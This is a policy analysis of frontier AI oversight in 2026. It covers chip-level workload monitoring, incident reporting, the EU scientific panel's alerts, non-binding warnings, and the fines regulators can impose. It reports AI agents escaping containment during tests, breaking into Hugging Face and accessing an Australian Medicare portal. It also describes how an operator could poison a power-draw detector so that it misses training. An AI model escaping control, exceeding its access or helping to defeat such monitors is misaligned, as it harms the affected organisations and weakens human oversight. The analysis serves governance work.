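An auditor who distrusts a company's logs could measure its chips directly. Kimpson (2026) tested this in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* by placing a current-sensing coil on a chip's power supply and recording 23.4 hours of idling, training and inference (running a finished model). Kimpson then built a detector from the idling and inference recordings alone, so it needed no examples of forbidden training. It flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows in which training took place, including training disguised in five ways. When training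 alternated with permitted work, the detector caught all 188 episodes, with a median delay of three seconds.

It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but if every chip in a cluster of 100,000 behaved this way, inspectors would face about 11,000 false alarms an hour. They could reduce this burden by investigating only when many chips raised alarms together, since a large training run uses thousands of chips at once.

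Kimpson found that the operator can also sabotage the detector at the start by secretly training a model while the inspector is recording "permitted" work. The detector can then learn to treat training as normal and miss it later.

For Dean and Larsen's purposes, a current sensor that separates training from inference would support an audit of the logs but could not replace one. Much capability research now consists of inference, such as the trial runs that models learn from in reinforcement learning, and the sensor may not be able to distinguish a researcher's inference from a customer's.

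### Visibility into automated AI research

IFP worries that AI could begin to speed up AI research inside a company before outsiders notice. It lists measurements that would reveal this, including how much compute goes to experiments designed by AI rather than by people, how often humans review AI's work, and how far ahead a company's internal models are of the ones it sells.

The gap between internal and public models may be the most useful of these for early warning. If internal models are six months ahead, a danger found by testing a released model has already existed for half a year. IFP would make publishing all of these measurements voluntary, but the company with the largest lead has the most reason to withhold them.

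IFP would limit legal duties to risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and documents describing how a model should behave. It supports parts of several bills in Congress. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require confidential summaries of the risks from internal use and a report of any critical incident within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would cover unreleased models that can substantially accelerate AI research without prompting. IFP also wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to receive at least $84 million a year and to place staff inside the leading companies, where they could see research that scheduled reports don't describe.

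### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI system gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found out in August, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days after the access. How much a reporting deadline could have helped depends on when in August OpenAI found out.

| | OpenAI aware on 1 August | OpenAI aware on 31 August |
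|---|---|---|
| Delay before OpenAI knew | 44 days | 74 days |
| Delay after OpenAI knew | 40 days | 10 days |
| Total delay with a 15-day deadline | 59 days | 84 days (no change) |
| Total delay with a 72-hour deadline | 47 days | 77 days |

On either date, more than half of the delay came before OpenAI knew, and no deadline that starts with awareness can shorten that part.

The existing deadlines would probably not have shortened the rest either. Unless the access led to injury or involved deception of the developer, it does not appear to fit California's definition of a critical safety incident. New York's 72-hour rule is modeled on California's and does not take effect until 2027. A report under the EU Code would have gone to the AI Office in Brussels. Even if California had required a report, it would have gone to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and someone there would have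 had to contact Canberra.

Data breach laws don't fill this gap, because they generally require the organisation that holds the data to report a breach, and the operator of a portal cannot report an intrusion it has not noticed.

OpenAI has proposed that developers monitor models in training and evaluation. This could have shortened the first part of the delay if the access took place during that work and the monitoring was good enough to catch it. A duty to tell the affected organisation within 72 hours would have shortened the second part by 7 to 37 days. The law requires neither measure. California's expert group has recommended broader incident reporting, but this would help the Australian government only if the reports also had to go to the affected organisation.

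### Objections to disclosure

Companies worry that disclosure will reveal trade secrets. IFP replies that the leading American and Chinese developers probably already know most industry-wide technical facts, and that the public interest in each company's automation of research outweighs the commercial sensitivity. It makes an exception for particular breakthroughs that foreign rivals lack. The reply is weaker for compute reports, because competitors could infer from a fortnightly breakdown when a company had begun a major training run. Giving the figures to an auditor immediately but publishing them a few months later would remove most of that problem.

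Security is a better reason for secrecy, because a public account of how a model escaped its controls could help someone repeat it, and a government database of such accounts would be a target for spies. SB 53 lets companies redact published documents for security reasons if they explain the redactions. In Illinois, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the state's own reports must not reveal information that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security. Brundage and colleagues propose showing the most sensitive material to a few auditors on the company's premises. These measures protect the information reasonably well, but the public must rely on the judgement of those who see it.

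The cost to small firms is a minor problem under present laws. A developer with revenue below $500 million is exempt from California's framework and internal-use duties, though it must still report incidents and publish basic information about its models. Any company in this position has started a training run costing roughly $100 million, so it can afford these disclosures. Continuous logging and auditing would cost much more, and requiring them of small developers would be hard to justify. Companies also face overlapping rules in several states. Illinois plans to accept compliance with federal requirements at least as strict as its own, once such requirements exist.

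The most serious objection is that companies will comply and reveal very little. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 against ten principles of AI governance and found only partial or vague alignment. The law also gives companies a reason to be vague, since specific commitments are easier to violate. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can, and argues that it holds developers to their safety commitments. It does so when a developer commits to test every model for a named capability before release, but a promise to take "appropriate" precautions gives the attorney general almost nothing to enforce, and an annual audit will not make that promise more specific. A state that wants informative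 reports will have to specify some of their contents, such as test scores, the thresholds they are compared with, and the date of each test.

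## How a non-binding warning can have force

An auditor or expert panel may conclude from a developer's disclosures that a model is dangerous, yet have no power to stop its release. The auditor or panel can still issue a non-binding warning, which is a formal statement of danger that the recipient has no legal duty to act on.

| Statement | Example | If the developer ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | "You should test the model on longer tasks." | It may miss something useful |
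| Warning | "This model can break into company networks." | The danger may come about |
| Threat | "If you release this model, we will stop buying from you." | The speaker carries out the threat |
| Order | "Withdraw this model by Friday." | A regulator or court can enforce it |

These categories overlap in practice. If a regulator can fine a company, the company will usually treat the regulator's warning as partly a threat, whatever the regulator intended.

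### How warnings change what companies do

A warning sometimes works by telling the developer something it didn't know. The developer usually knows its own model best, but a government may have secret intelligence about attackers, and a coordinator may have heard about the same flaw from a rival. Companies also miss things about their own systems. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told reporters in Lisbon that companies are sometimes unaware of what their agents are doing. New information is enough if the developer would have acted had it known, but makes no difference if it already knew and had decided to accept the risk.

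Customers, investors and insurers may also react, which can cost the developer money even if it thinks the warning is wrong. Suppose an insurer covers a developer for $500 million and puts the chance of a claim at 0.1% a year, so its expected cost is $500,000 a year. If the insurer raises its estimate to 1% because of a warning, the expected cost becomes $5 million a year, and the insurer will raise the premium or withdraw. Pressure from customers is less reliable, because some will take a warning that a model is exceptionally good at hacking as evidence that it is exceptionally capable, and want it more. Compute concentration also weakens this pressure, because if only a few companies can afford to train the best models, worried customers have few alternatives.

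A warning can also matter in court, as evidence that a company knew about a danger. Under a well-known American test, which Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a defendant is negligent if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent:

*B* < *P* × *L*

Skipping a precaution is negligent when *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm and *L* its size. Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million and would prevent a $1 billion loss. If the company could reasonably put the probability at 1%, the expected loss is $10 million and skipping the safeguard is not negligent. If a credible warning should have raised its estimate to 5%, the expected loss is $50 million and skipping the safeguard is negligent. A specific warning addressed to the company is much better evidence than a general one addressed to the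 industry.

Liability works poorly for the largest harms because a company cannot pay more than it has. If a company has $100 billion and a 1% chance of causing $700 billion in damage, the expected harm is $7 billion, but the company's expected loss is $1 billion. It has no financial reason to spend more than $1 billion on prevention. Companies may also discourage staff and contractors from putting warnings in writing if they expect a court to read them.

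Finally, a warning can help rivals stop together. Suppose two developers each have to decide whether to pause, and one of them values the outcomes as follows:

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pauses | 4 | 0 |
| Developer continues | 3 | 2 |

If the developer thinks its rival will pause with probability *p*, pausing is worth 4*p* and continuing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Pausing is better if *p* is above two-thirds. A public warning can raise *p* because each developer knows that the other has heard it, and private letters to the two companies would not have this effect. Reacting separately to the same public warning is also legally safer for the developers than negotiating a pause, because competition law mainly covers agreements between rivals.

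But suppose that overtaking a paused rival is worth 5 instead of 3. Continuing is then better whatever the rival does, and a warning cannot produce a pause unless it changes these values. A warning can therefore coordinate developers only if they would prefer to stop if their rivals did.

### The EU's qualified alert

A warning can also start a legal procedure, as the EU's qualified alert is designed to do. *Article 90* of the AI Act, published online by the European Commission, says the scientific panel may send an alert to the AI Office if the panel has "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk. This is a low standard because the panel does not have to prove that the model is dangerous.

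The alert must give a point of contact at the developer, the relevant facts, the panel's reasons, and anything else the panel considers relevant. The panel does not have to include a test score or propose a remedy.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure. Members can start preparing an alert at any time on their own initiative, but issuing it takes a simple majority of the panel's members, which is 31 votes on a panel of 60. An absence therefore has the same effect as a vote against. If only 40 members voted, 31 of them, or 78%, would have to be in favour. The panel may be able to make this threshold easier to reach, because its rules of procedure can provide for a silence procedure, in which members who do not object count as agreeing.

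The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use the Commission's powers to demand documents, evaluate the model or request corrective measures. The two weeks start when it receives a complete alert, so it can extend the process by asking for more information. It must inform the European AI Board, which represents the member states, before it takes any measure. If it decides to do nothing, it closes the alert.

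An alert legally requires the AI Office to make a decision by a deadline, but it does not require companies to do anything. A letter from a worried scientist to the same officials would not create that obligation.

The European Commission's regulation requires the AI Office to give the panel its reasons if it refuses to help the panel obtain documents, and to report regularly to the Board on such requests. The regulation contains no equivalent duties for alerts that the AI Office closes, so an official who wanted to ignore an alert could close it within two weeks without explaining why.

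The panel's other problem is evidence, because it cannot itself demand documents from a developer. A member appointed as rapporteur by the Secretariat must first get the support of a third of the panel (20 members) and then ask the AI Office. The rapporteur has to show that they could not complete the task without the documents, and the AI Office decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate. The AI Office therefore controls much of the evidence for the alerts that are supposed to make it act. Without its help, members have to rely on published tests, news reports and their own research.

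The Commission also pays members only for tasks the AI Office has requested, so they are not paid for alerts they begin on their own initiative. Together, these rules will probably make alerts rare and limit them to dangers that are already partly public.

### The panel's first six months

The European Commission's press release *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (1 June 2026) announced the appointment of the panel's 60 members for two-year terms. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) lists the panel as one of the AI Act's three advisory bodies, alongside the AI Board and an Advisory Forum. The Commission's list of members includes Yoshua Bengio, Markus Anderljung and Miles Brundage, and the members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair. Members may not work for AI providers or have contracts with them that could affect their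 independence.

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, about three weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, the Commission sent safety questions to roughly ten companies with the most advanced models, including Chinese ones. It also sent questions on copyright and training data to about 20 companies.

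On 9 October, the panel held a special meeting with Virkkunen. They discussed incidents in which developers had lost control of models, how well people can still monitor models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.

Five days later, Euronews reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. The Next Web relayed the report in *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) but had not verified it. According to Euronews, both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. If that is right, voluntary cooperation gave the AI Office less than it needed, even after incidents that made headlines worldwide.

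The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. Virkkunen said the companies had been reporting incidents, as the law requires, but the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She said information requests were the usual first step and that a formal investigation was also possible.

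The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that since the October meeting the panel had contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies had to describe every case in which a model had broken out of containment, state whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had changed as a result. These were probably the questions of 6 November, but the Commission does not date them. At the meeting, members began planning work on evaluations, hacking, manipulation, weapons and loss of control.

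None of these accounts mentions a qualified alert, and there was no public sign of one by early December. The panel could have issued one privately. The implementing regulation requires the Commission to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, with exceptions for confidential material, but does not expressly mention alerts.

So far, the panel has influenced developers as an adviser. Its questions gained force when the AI Office included them in requests backed by the Commission's enforcement powers. The panel appears not to have issued an alert, but this is weak evidence that the alert mechanism has failed, because the AI Office was already pursuing these incidents and an alert would have added little. An alert would matter more if officials were ignoring a danger or had not heard of it.

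An alert's force would also depend on whether the Commission had jurisdiction. Constantin reports that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers testing, because the law exempts research. If it does not, an alert about a model that escaped during a test could start a procedure that the Commission had no power to finish.

### The duty to explain

Financial supervisors have more experience with non-binding warnings. The EU created the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) in 2010, after the financial crisis, to watch for dangers to the financial system as a whole. The ESRB sends warnings and recommendations to governments and supervisors but cannot give orders, so they decide what to require of banks.

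The board's founding regulation does not require anyone to act on a warning. The addressee of a recommendation, however, must "act or explain", which means reporting what it has done or justifying doing nothing. If the board finds the justification inadequate, it informs the European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' ministers meet. The board can adopt a warning by simple majority but needs two-thirds of the votes for a recommendation.

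The board also grades how well addressees have complied with each recommendation, from fully compliant to non-compliant, and judges whether an explanation for inaction is sufficient. These grades measure whether an authority did what the board asked, so they are less informative about whether the risk fell as a result.

The board's decisions on housing markets give some idea of how far a bare warning goes.

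| Decisions adopted in | Countries warned | Countries given recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 8 | 0 |
| 2019 | 5 | 6 |
| 2021 | 5 | 2 |

All six countries that received recommendations in 2019 had received warnings in 2016, so in the board's judgement, three-quarters of the countries it had first warned still had not done enough three years later. Several had taken some measures in the meantime, but nobody can tell how many they would have taken without the warning.

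Austria was also among the eight and received a recommendation in 2021. Its authorities had issued non-binding guidelines for mortgage lending in 2018, and legally binding limits followed in August 2022, more than five years after the warning but only months after the board published its recommendation. Housing debt builds up slowly enough for such a delay to be tolerable. At the recent pace of AI progress, the most advanced model at the time of a warning would be obsolete well within five years.

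Requiring the AI Office to explain why it closes a qualified alert would add little burden. The Office could still close the alert, but it would have to give the panel and the Board its reasons and publish them where security allowed. An official who has to defend inaction in writing is likely to look at the evidence more carefully, and would have more to answer for if the danger later occurred.

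### Warnings with no procedure behind them

Most expert warnings about AI come with no procedure for responding to them. The International AI Safety Report is the best known example. Governments commissioned it after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, and more than a hundred experts contribute to it. It summarises the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do and how it might cause harm, but deliberately avoids recommending particular policies. When its February 2026 edition warned that testing had become harder because models could detect when they were being studied, no developer or government had to reply.

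The UN has a similar body with 40 members, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. On 21 September 2026, the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced a brief on the Hugging Face attack. The panel found that three conditions for losing control of AI had come together in a real system: a goal its developers did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. It warned that stopping this attack did not guarantee that people could control more capable agents, though it did not predict a severe loss of control. The panel released the brief while world leaders were meeting in New York, which probably got it more attention but did not oblige any of them to respond.

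In October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries went further and asked for specific measures in an open letter (Report, *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, 2026). They called for an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents, and they wanted developers to keep frontier models disconnected from outside networks at first. They argued that voluntary commitments were not enough. A few days earlier, Virkkunen had told Reuters that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. The proposed body did not exist, so no official had the job of answering the scientists.

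Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel, signed the letter and sits on the EU's panel. He could give much the same warning through all four, but only the EU's panel could require an official to make a decision about it within two weeks. Because he is involved in all four, their warnings are not fully independent of one another.

Warnings without a procedure have advantages. The people who issue them can address every country at once, without waiting for a committee majority or permission to see documents. They can also discuss dangers that no law covers, including those from models that exist only inside a company. Such warnings can inform people and may encourage rivals to slow down together. But in a lawsuit, they would be weaker evidence than a warning about a named model, since every developer could claim that the general warning was about someone else.

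### Evaluation without a veto

A government can also require a developer to obtain a warning while leaving the developer free to ignore it. OpenAI proposed this in June 2026 in a blueprint for a US federal law. Khan (2026) reviews each provision of the blueprint in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research organisation.

Under the proposal, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would evaluate the most capable models before public release and recommend safeguards. The developer, not CAISI, would decide whether to release the model, but it would have to publish the findings and its response to them. This requirement is close to the ESRB's duty to explain, except that it applies directly to companies. If CAISI missed a deadline set in law for finishing its evaluation, the developer could release the model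 without penalty.

Khan considers such an evaluation closer to advisory than mandatory. Before release, the main pressure on the developer is the risk to its reputation. After release, the developer may face liability for severe harm. Khan thinks this combination is workable for most risks but weakest for catastrophes, because neither disclosure nor a later lawsuit prevents the release or undoes the damage.

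The deadline creates a further weakness. Suppose CAISI has two teams, each evaluation takes a team 30 days, and the deadline is 45 days after a developer submits its model. If four developers submit models on the same day, the teams finish two evaluations on day 30 and the other two on day 60, so the last two models can go on sale on day 45 without any findings. This could easily happen, since competitors often release models within weeks of each other, and a developer that expected bad results could deliberately submit at a busy time. Khan suggests replacing automatic permission with a limited extension. In this example, 15 days would be enough.

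More staff would also help. Khan says a draft House bill implies funding of about $100 million a year, and expects the cost of experts to be a tighter constraint than the cost of computing. The blueprint would also have CAISI certify private assessors, but Khan argues that because there are only about five frontier developers, the government might be faster and more independent if it did the assessments itself.

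The content of CAISI's findings is just as uncertain, because there are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control or recursive self-improvement, two of the main dangers it would track under the blueprint. CAISI would develop the methods with the companies it evaluates and rely partly on those companies' measurements. Khan would let companies contribute but have CAISI publish the methods, keep the final say over them and get independent experts to check them. Without an agreed threshold, a developer could publish an unfavourable finding alongside a plausible explanation of why it did not matter, and few readers could judge whether the explanation was sound.

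The liability provisions are also unfinished. The blueprint rejects blanket protection from lawsuits, but it does not define the standard of care or specify who could sue. It leaves open whether following the rules would be a complete defence or only evidence that the developer had been careful. If a developer released a model after CAISI had warned of a specific danger, the warning would be powerful evidence in court, unless the law treated the evaluation itself as proof of care.

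The best argument for withholding a veto from evaluators is that they make mistakes. How probable a danger must be before an evaluator acts depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If a 1% probability of danger justifies blocking a release, and a mistaken public warning does a tenth as much harm as a mistaken block, a probability of about 0.1% justifies a warning. An evaluator without a veto can therefore speak earlier and on weaker evidence. Khan also accepts that a legitimate aim is to keep a single government office from deciding which models people may use.

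This argument supports warnings at low probabilities, but it does not show that an evaluator should be powerless when the evidence is strong. Eight days after OpenAI published its blueprint, Anthropic proposed a system modelled on American aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. If a developer would fix a serious flaw once it became public, the two proposals would often lead to the same result. They differ when a developer is willing to dispute the finding publicly, because under OpenAI's proposal the developer could still release the model.

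## What sanctions regulators can impose and how far they reach

If a developer releases a model despite a public warning, regulators may still fine the developer, order it to correct a fault, or restrict the model in a market or withdraw it. A government might also cut off a developer's access to chips or rented computing, although neither the EU's AI Act nor the laws of California and New York provide for this.

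### Fines and orders in Europe

Article 101 of the EU's AI Act caps fines for providers of general-purpose AI models at 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million cap applies to providers with turnover below €500 million, so a start-up with a turnover of €50 million could be fined up to 30% of it.

According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Commission can fine a provider if it finds that the provider intentionally or negligently broke the Act's rules, ignored a request for information or answered it misleadingly, refused access to a model, or failed to carry out a measure under Article 93. Those measures include reducing a systemic risk and restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model.

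A provider that refuses to withdraw a model faces a fine under the same 3% cap. If it earns a fifth of its revenue in Europe, one such fine would cost less than two months of its European sales, so the Commission might have to fine it more than once.

The Commission can order interim measures when there is an urgent risk of serious harm, under a regulation that took effect on 10 August 2026 and appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). It can keep a model off the market on a preliminary finding that the provider broke the law, before opening proceedings that could lead to a fine.

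For evaluations, the same regulation lets the Commission ask for a model's source code, its weights and every level of access the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing, which makes it harder for the provider to learn the tests and train for them.

In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema, an executive at the data-protection company Veeam, expects regulators to issue more orders than large fines in the first year. He says an order to stop using a system until it complies could hurt a company more than a single fine.

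The AI Act's heaviest fines are for banned uses of AI, not for unsafe frontier models. Since 2 December, a company that offers a system for making non-consensual sexual images has faced a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The cap is less than half as high for a frontier developer that negligently fails to reduce the risk of a biological attack.

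### Penalties in the American states

California's SB 53 sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The penalty applies to large frontier developers that fail to publish a required document, make certain false statements, fail to report an incident or break their own safety framework. A developer with little revenue could therefore train a model above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and face no penalty under SB 53, but the EU could fine it €15 million.

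New York's amended RAISE Act allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the version the legislature originally passed. Illinois's SB 315 resembles the other two laws, but the audits it requires from 2028 should make violations easier to find.

SB 53 does not let the attorney general take a model off the market. Its penalties mostly concern what a company wrote, reported or promised. A developer could release a dangerous model, describe the danger accurately and follow a weak framework without breaking the law.

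### Taking away chips or cloud access

Cutting off a developer's computing power would be a far more drastic sanction than any of these fines. The United States already uses export controls to keep advanced chips from Chinese companies, and a government could in principle order cloud companies to stop serving a particular developer.

The effect of cutting off a developer's compute would depend on who owns the chips. Anthropic rents most of its compute, so an order to Amazon and Google could halt much of its work within hours. Google owns its chips, so a government would have to shut down Google's data centres to achieve the same result. Concentrated ownership therefore makes this sanction easier to use against companies that rent compute than against those that own the most.

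It would also be a clumsy way to deal with one dangerous model, because the developer's safety researchers would lose their computing power and customers would lose access to its harmless models. A narrower order could limit only large training jobs, but the cloud company would have to distinguish them from other work.

Export controls can restrict models as well as chips. Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* reports that the US government severely restricted the distribution of Anthropic's Mythos outside the country. The restriction was a precaution rather than a punishment, but it shows that a government can limit the market for a frontier model without first proving that its developer broke a safety law.

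### When a penalty deters

A fine deters a company that cares only about money if

*p* × *F* > *G*

where *p* is the chance that the regulator catches and punishes the violation, *F* is the fine and *G* is what the company gains by breaking the rule.

Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion. At that rate, a company earns $1 million in about eight minutes and 3% of its annual revenue in about eleven days.

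Suppose a developer of this size skips some required tests and releases a model two weeks early, and this raises its revenue over those two weeks by 5%, or about $125 million. Suppose also that its turnover the year before was $20 billion and that a fifth of its revenue now comes from the EU.

| Sanction | Cost to the developer | Time to earn it back | Chance of punishment needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
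| California, one violation | $1 million | 8 minutes | Cannot deter |
| New York, repeat violation | $3 million | 24 minutes | Cannot deter |
| EU maximum, on last year's turnover | $600 million | 3.4 days | 21% |
| EU maximum, if it used current revenue | $1.95 billion | 11 days | 6.4% |
| Three months off the EU market | $3.25 billion | 18 days | 3.8% |

California's penalty alone would not deter this developer, even if the state caught every violation. The attorney general would have to prove more than 125 violations, and win the maximum penalty for each, to cancel out the developer's gain. A court judgment could still matter if it frightened investors or helped someone else sue.

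The EU's maximum fine is large enough to deter a developer only if the developer expects the Commission to impose it, and regulators rarely start with the maximum. If the developer expected a fine of $150 million, a quarter of the EU cap, the chance of punishment would have to exceed 83% for the fine to deter it.

A ban is the strongest sanction in the table even under modest assumptions. However, the figures are for lost revenue. The loss of profit would be smaller because a company that cannot serve European customers can use the chips for something else. With compute as scarce as it was in 2026, it might find other customers quickly.

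### A cap based on last year's sales

Fast growth weakens the European cap. Sherwood News reported in 2026 that, according to OpenAI's finance chief, the company's annualised revenue had passed $20 billion during 2025. Unnamed sources quoted by Axios put it near $70 billion by late September 2026.

A growing company's revenue for a year is lower than its annualized revenue at the end of that year. OpenAI's 2025 revenue was therefore probably below $20 billion, and its maximum fine in 2026, at 3% of that revenue, was probably below about $600 million. That is about 0.9% of its annualized September revenue.

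In competition cases, the Commission bases the cap on fines on turnover from the year before its decision, so the figure is most out of date in December. If it does the same under the AI Act and OpenAI's 2026 turnover is $40 billion, the cap would double from $600 million to $1.2 billion on 1 January 2027. A slow investigation of a growing company can therefore lead to a larger fine.

The cap also varies greatly between developers for reasons unrelated to danger. The law firm Freshfields' guide *EU AI Act unpacked 11 understanding fines under the AI Act* interprets the 3% as a share of the whole corporate group's turnover. Google's parent, Alphabet, had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025, so a violation at Google DeepMind could bring a fine of up to about $12 billion, around twenty times OpenAI's maximum for the same conduct. Most of that revenue comes from advertising, but the group can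 also afford a larger fine.

### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within four weeks of gaining its enforcement powers. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August.

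Accounts also differ on how many companies received each set of questions. Mondaq reports that more than 30 companies were asked about copyright and training data, in addition to those asked about safety. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* puts the total for both subjects at more than 30, which fits TVN24's figures of roughly ten and 20.

Mätzler notes that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". A company that makes an ordinary AI system does not have to answer a "simple" request, though the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. But Article 101 lets the Commission fine providers of general-purpose models for failing to answer as well as for misleading answers.

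The Commission's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' attacks on outside organisations has led to further requests, but the Commission has not publicly concluded that either company broke the law.

No fine or corrective order against a frontier developer under the AI Act had become public by early December. Four months is too short to conclude that the Commission will not use its powers, and its requests for information have already had some effect. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that the Commission says companies have handed over information, though its spokesman declined to give details.

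### What American authorities have done

The US Federal Trade Commission confirmed in September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. On 14 October, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which resemble subpoenas, for documents about safety incidents. Axios reported the demands based on one person familiar with the investigation, and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises that report.

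The FTC has no federal frontier AI law to enforce. It would probably have to show that a company treated consumers unfairly or deceived them, for instance by exaggerating its safeguards. It generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of this kind, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company breaks it. In 2019, Facebook paid $5 billion, about 9% of its revenue for the previous year, for violating a 2012 privacy order. So an FTC order could lead to a larger penalty than the AI Act allows, but only after a second violation.

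California appears not to have announced any penalty under SB 53 in the law's first eleven months. The attack on Hugging Face probably did not count as a reportable incident, so the attorney general would need another ground to penalize OpenAI, such as a false statement or a failure to follow its own framework. New York's law was not yet in force.

A legal non-profit has sued OpenAI in San Francisco under California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. A successful suit of this kind would matter beyond the damages, because computer crime laws apply to a break-in whether or not the model that carried it out is on sale.

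### Does the AI Act cover models inside a company?

The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market" (Springlex, *Article 101 Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*). OpenAI and Anthropic were testing their models when the attacks happened, so this exclusion gives them an obvious defence.

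Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act very clearly does not apply to development and testing. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test. The competition lawyer Huijts argues that internal research models and testing before release generally fall outside the Act. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the law, agree and want to close the gap.

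A Commission official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase," but said that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face had European customers. The Commission compares the case to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier has similarly said in public that the Act can apply from the testing phase if a developer loses control of a model and this affects the EU's internal market.

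The lawyers have the better argument about a model that its developer has never sold or used in a service, because the exclusion depends on whether the developer has placed the model on the market, not on the effects of a test. The Commission's comparison is a good reason to have a rule covering such models, but weaker evidence that the existing law contains one.

The Commission's case is stronger for a model that is already on sale. The exclusion covers research before release, so a company that lets a commercial model attack someone during a later test cannot easily rely on the exclusion. Help Net Security reports that three Claude models were involved in Anthropic's incidents. If any of them was on the European market at the time, the Commission could pursue that part of the case without settling the wider dispute.

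Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, notes that developers must have dealt with a model's safety risks by the time it reaches the market. An escape during testing could therefore be evidence that the model was unsafe when its developer later released it, even if the escape itself was not a violation. This argument would not apply to a model that the developer keeps for its own researchers, which may be its most capable one.

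The attacks happened before Article 101 began to apply on 2 August 2026, so the companies could also argue that the Commission cannot fine them for conduct before that date. A misleading answer to the AI Office's questions would be a new violation, so the Commission may find it easier to punish a company for such an answer than for the incident.

Even under the Commission's broad reading, Article 101 applies only to providers, so the Commission could not use it to fine an independent evaluator that let a developer's model escape. In October, Virkkunen mentioned loss-of-control incidents at independent evaluators as well as at developers, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

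### Proof takes time and staff

The Commission must give a company at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings and, on request, access to the case file. It has five years to impose a fine, counted from the violation or, if the violation is continuing, from the day it ends. These rules protect companies from arbitrary punishment, but a developer might not pay a fine until its model is several generations old.

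The Commission's case against the shopping platform Temu gives an idea of how long enforcement takes, although it falls under the Digital Services Act, a different EU law. The Commission opened the investigation in 2024 and fined Temu €200 million in May 2026, at least 16 months later. At the pace AISI estimated, the length of hacking task that leading models can complete would grow roughly tenfold in that time. TechCentral.ie's *EU warns Temu of hefty fine as banned products keep appearing* reports that the Commission still found the company's safety checks inadequate after the fine.

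The AI Office is also small for its task. The New Indian Express reports that it has about 125 staff. An earlier count by Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, suggests that fewer than a third of its staff work on safety. Benifei wants more technical staff and stronger political backing for them.

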